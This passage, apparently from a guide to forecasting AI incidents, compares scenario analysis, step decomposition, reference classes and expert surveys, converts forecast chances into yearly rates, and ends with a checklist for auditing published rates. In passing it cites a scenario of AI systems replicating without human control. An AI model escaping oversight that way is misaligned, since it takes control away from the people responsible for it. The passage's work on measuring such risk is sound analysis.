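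Past events are also a poor guide to harms that have never occurred. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience. It proposes systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios to which analysts can assign probabilities. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method from intelligence work called indications and warning, in which analysts watch for signs that an event is approaching. Both approaches can alert people to something new, but neither yields a frequency by itself.

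A forecaster can get numbers from a scenario by breaking it into steps. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes AI systems that spread without human control, and supports this scenario with separate forecasts of when they could do so, whether anything would trigger it, and how many there would be. Each step can be based on different evidence, such as capability tests for the first. But errors multiply across the steps, as they do when someone estimates each stage at which an event can be left out of a database.

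Forecasters can also borrow a base rate from outside AI. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected candidate reference classes for the risk of human extinction, including the fate of intelligent species and earlier threats that people plausibly thought could end humanity, and listed reasons for and against each. For instance, biological causes of extinction may be quite different from causes related to advanced AI. These comparisons provide a long history where AI has almost none, but the answer depends heavily on which comparison the forecaster finds convincing.

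Forecasts can also come from surveys of experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* found that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute asked some of its questions separately for slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected reported cybercrime losses in 2031 to be $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. This separates disagreement about the speed of AI progress from disagreement about AI's effects. But unlike a count of events, expert judgment doesn't follow a fixed procedure that another person could repeat.

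These forecasts and base rates are easier to compare after turning the chance formula around:

rate = −ln(1 − chance) ÷ T

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp. In January 2025 the forecasters on the Metaculus question about AI malfunctions gave a 75% chance over about seven years, which implies a rate of 0.2 events a year, or one every five years. If a search of the previous ten years had found no qualifying event, the gamma method would give only a 23% chance over the next seven. To defend 75%, a forecaster would need to argue that the coming years will be more dangerous than the past ten, and the growth in AI use might well support that argument.

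The institute's experts gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven event by 2050, and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 if it happened at all, which implies a chance of about 31% by 2035. The implied rate is about 4% a year both before and after 2035, which is surprisingly steady for such a fast-changing technology. These figures are approximate because they combine median answers. The rate is a fifth of the one from Metaculus, but the Metaculus question sets a damage threshold only a hundredth as high, so the two groups may not disagree.

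### Checking someone else's rate

These questions should expose most problems in a published rate:

1. Does the rate concern records, recorded events or all events, and does the forecast that uses it concern the same thing?
2. Is there a list with one line per event, a source for each, and a label that separates simulations, tests with outside effect and events in deployment?
3. Has someone merged the duplicates and noted which events share a cause?
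4. What is the date of the copy, and do the events carry the date they happened or the date of disclosure?
5. Did the analyst choose the period before seeing the events, or draw it around a cluster?
6. If the analyst corrected for missing events, where does the recording chance come from, and what happens to the rate if that chance is half as large?
7. Does the exposure cover the same activity as the events, and does the trend survive a different measure of use?
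8. Does the margin of error allow for a small count and for clusters?
9. Which models, permissions and reporting rules have changed since the last event on the list?
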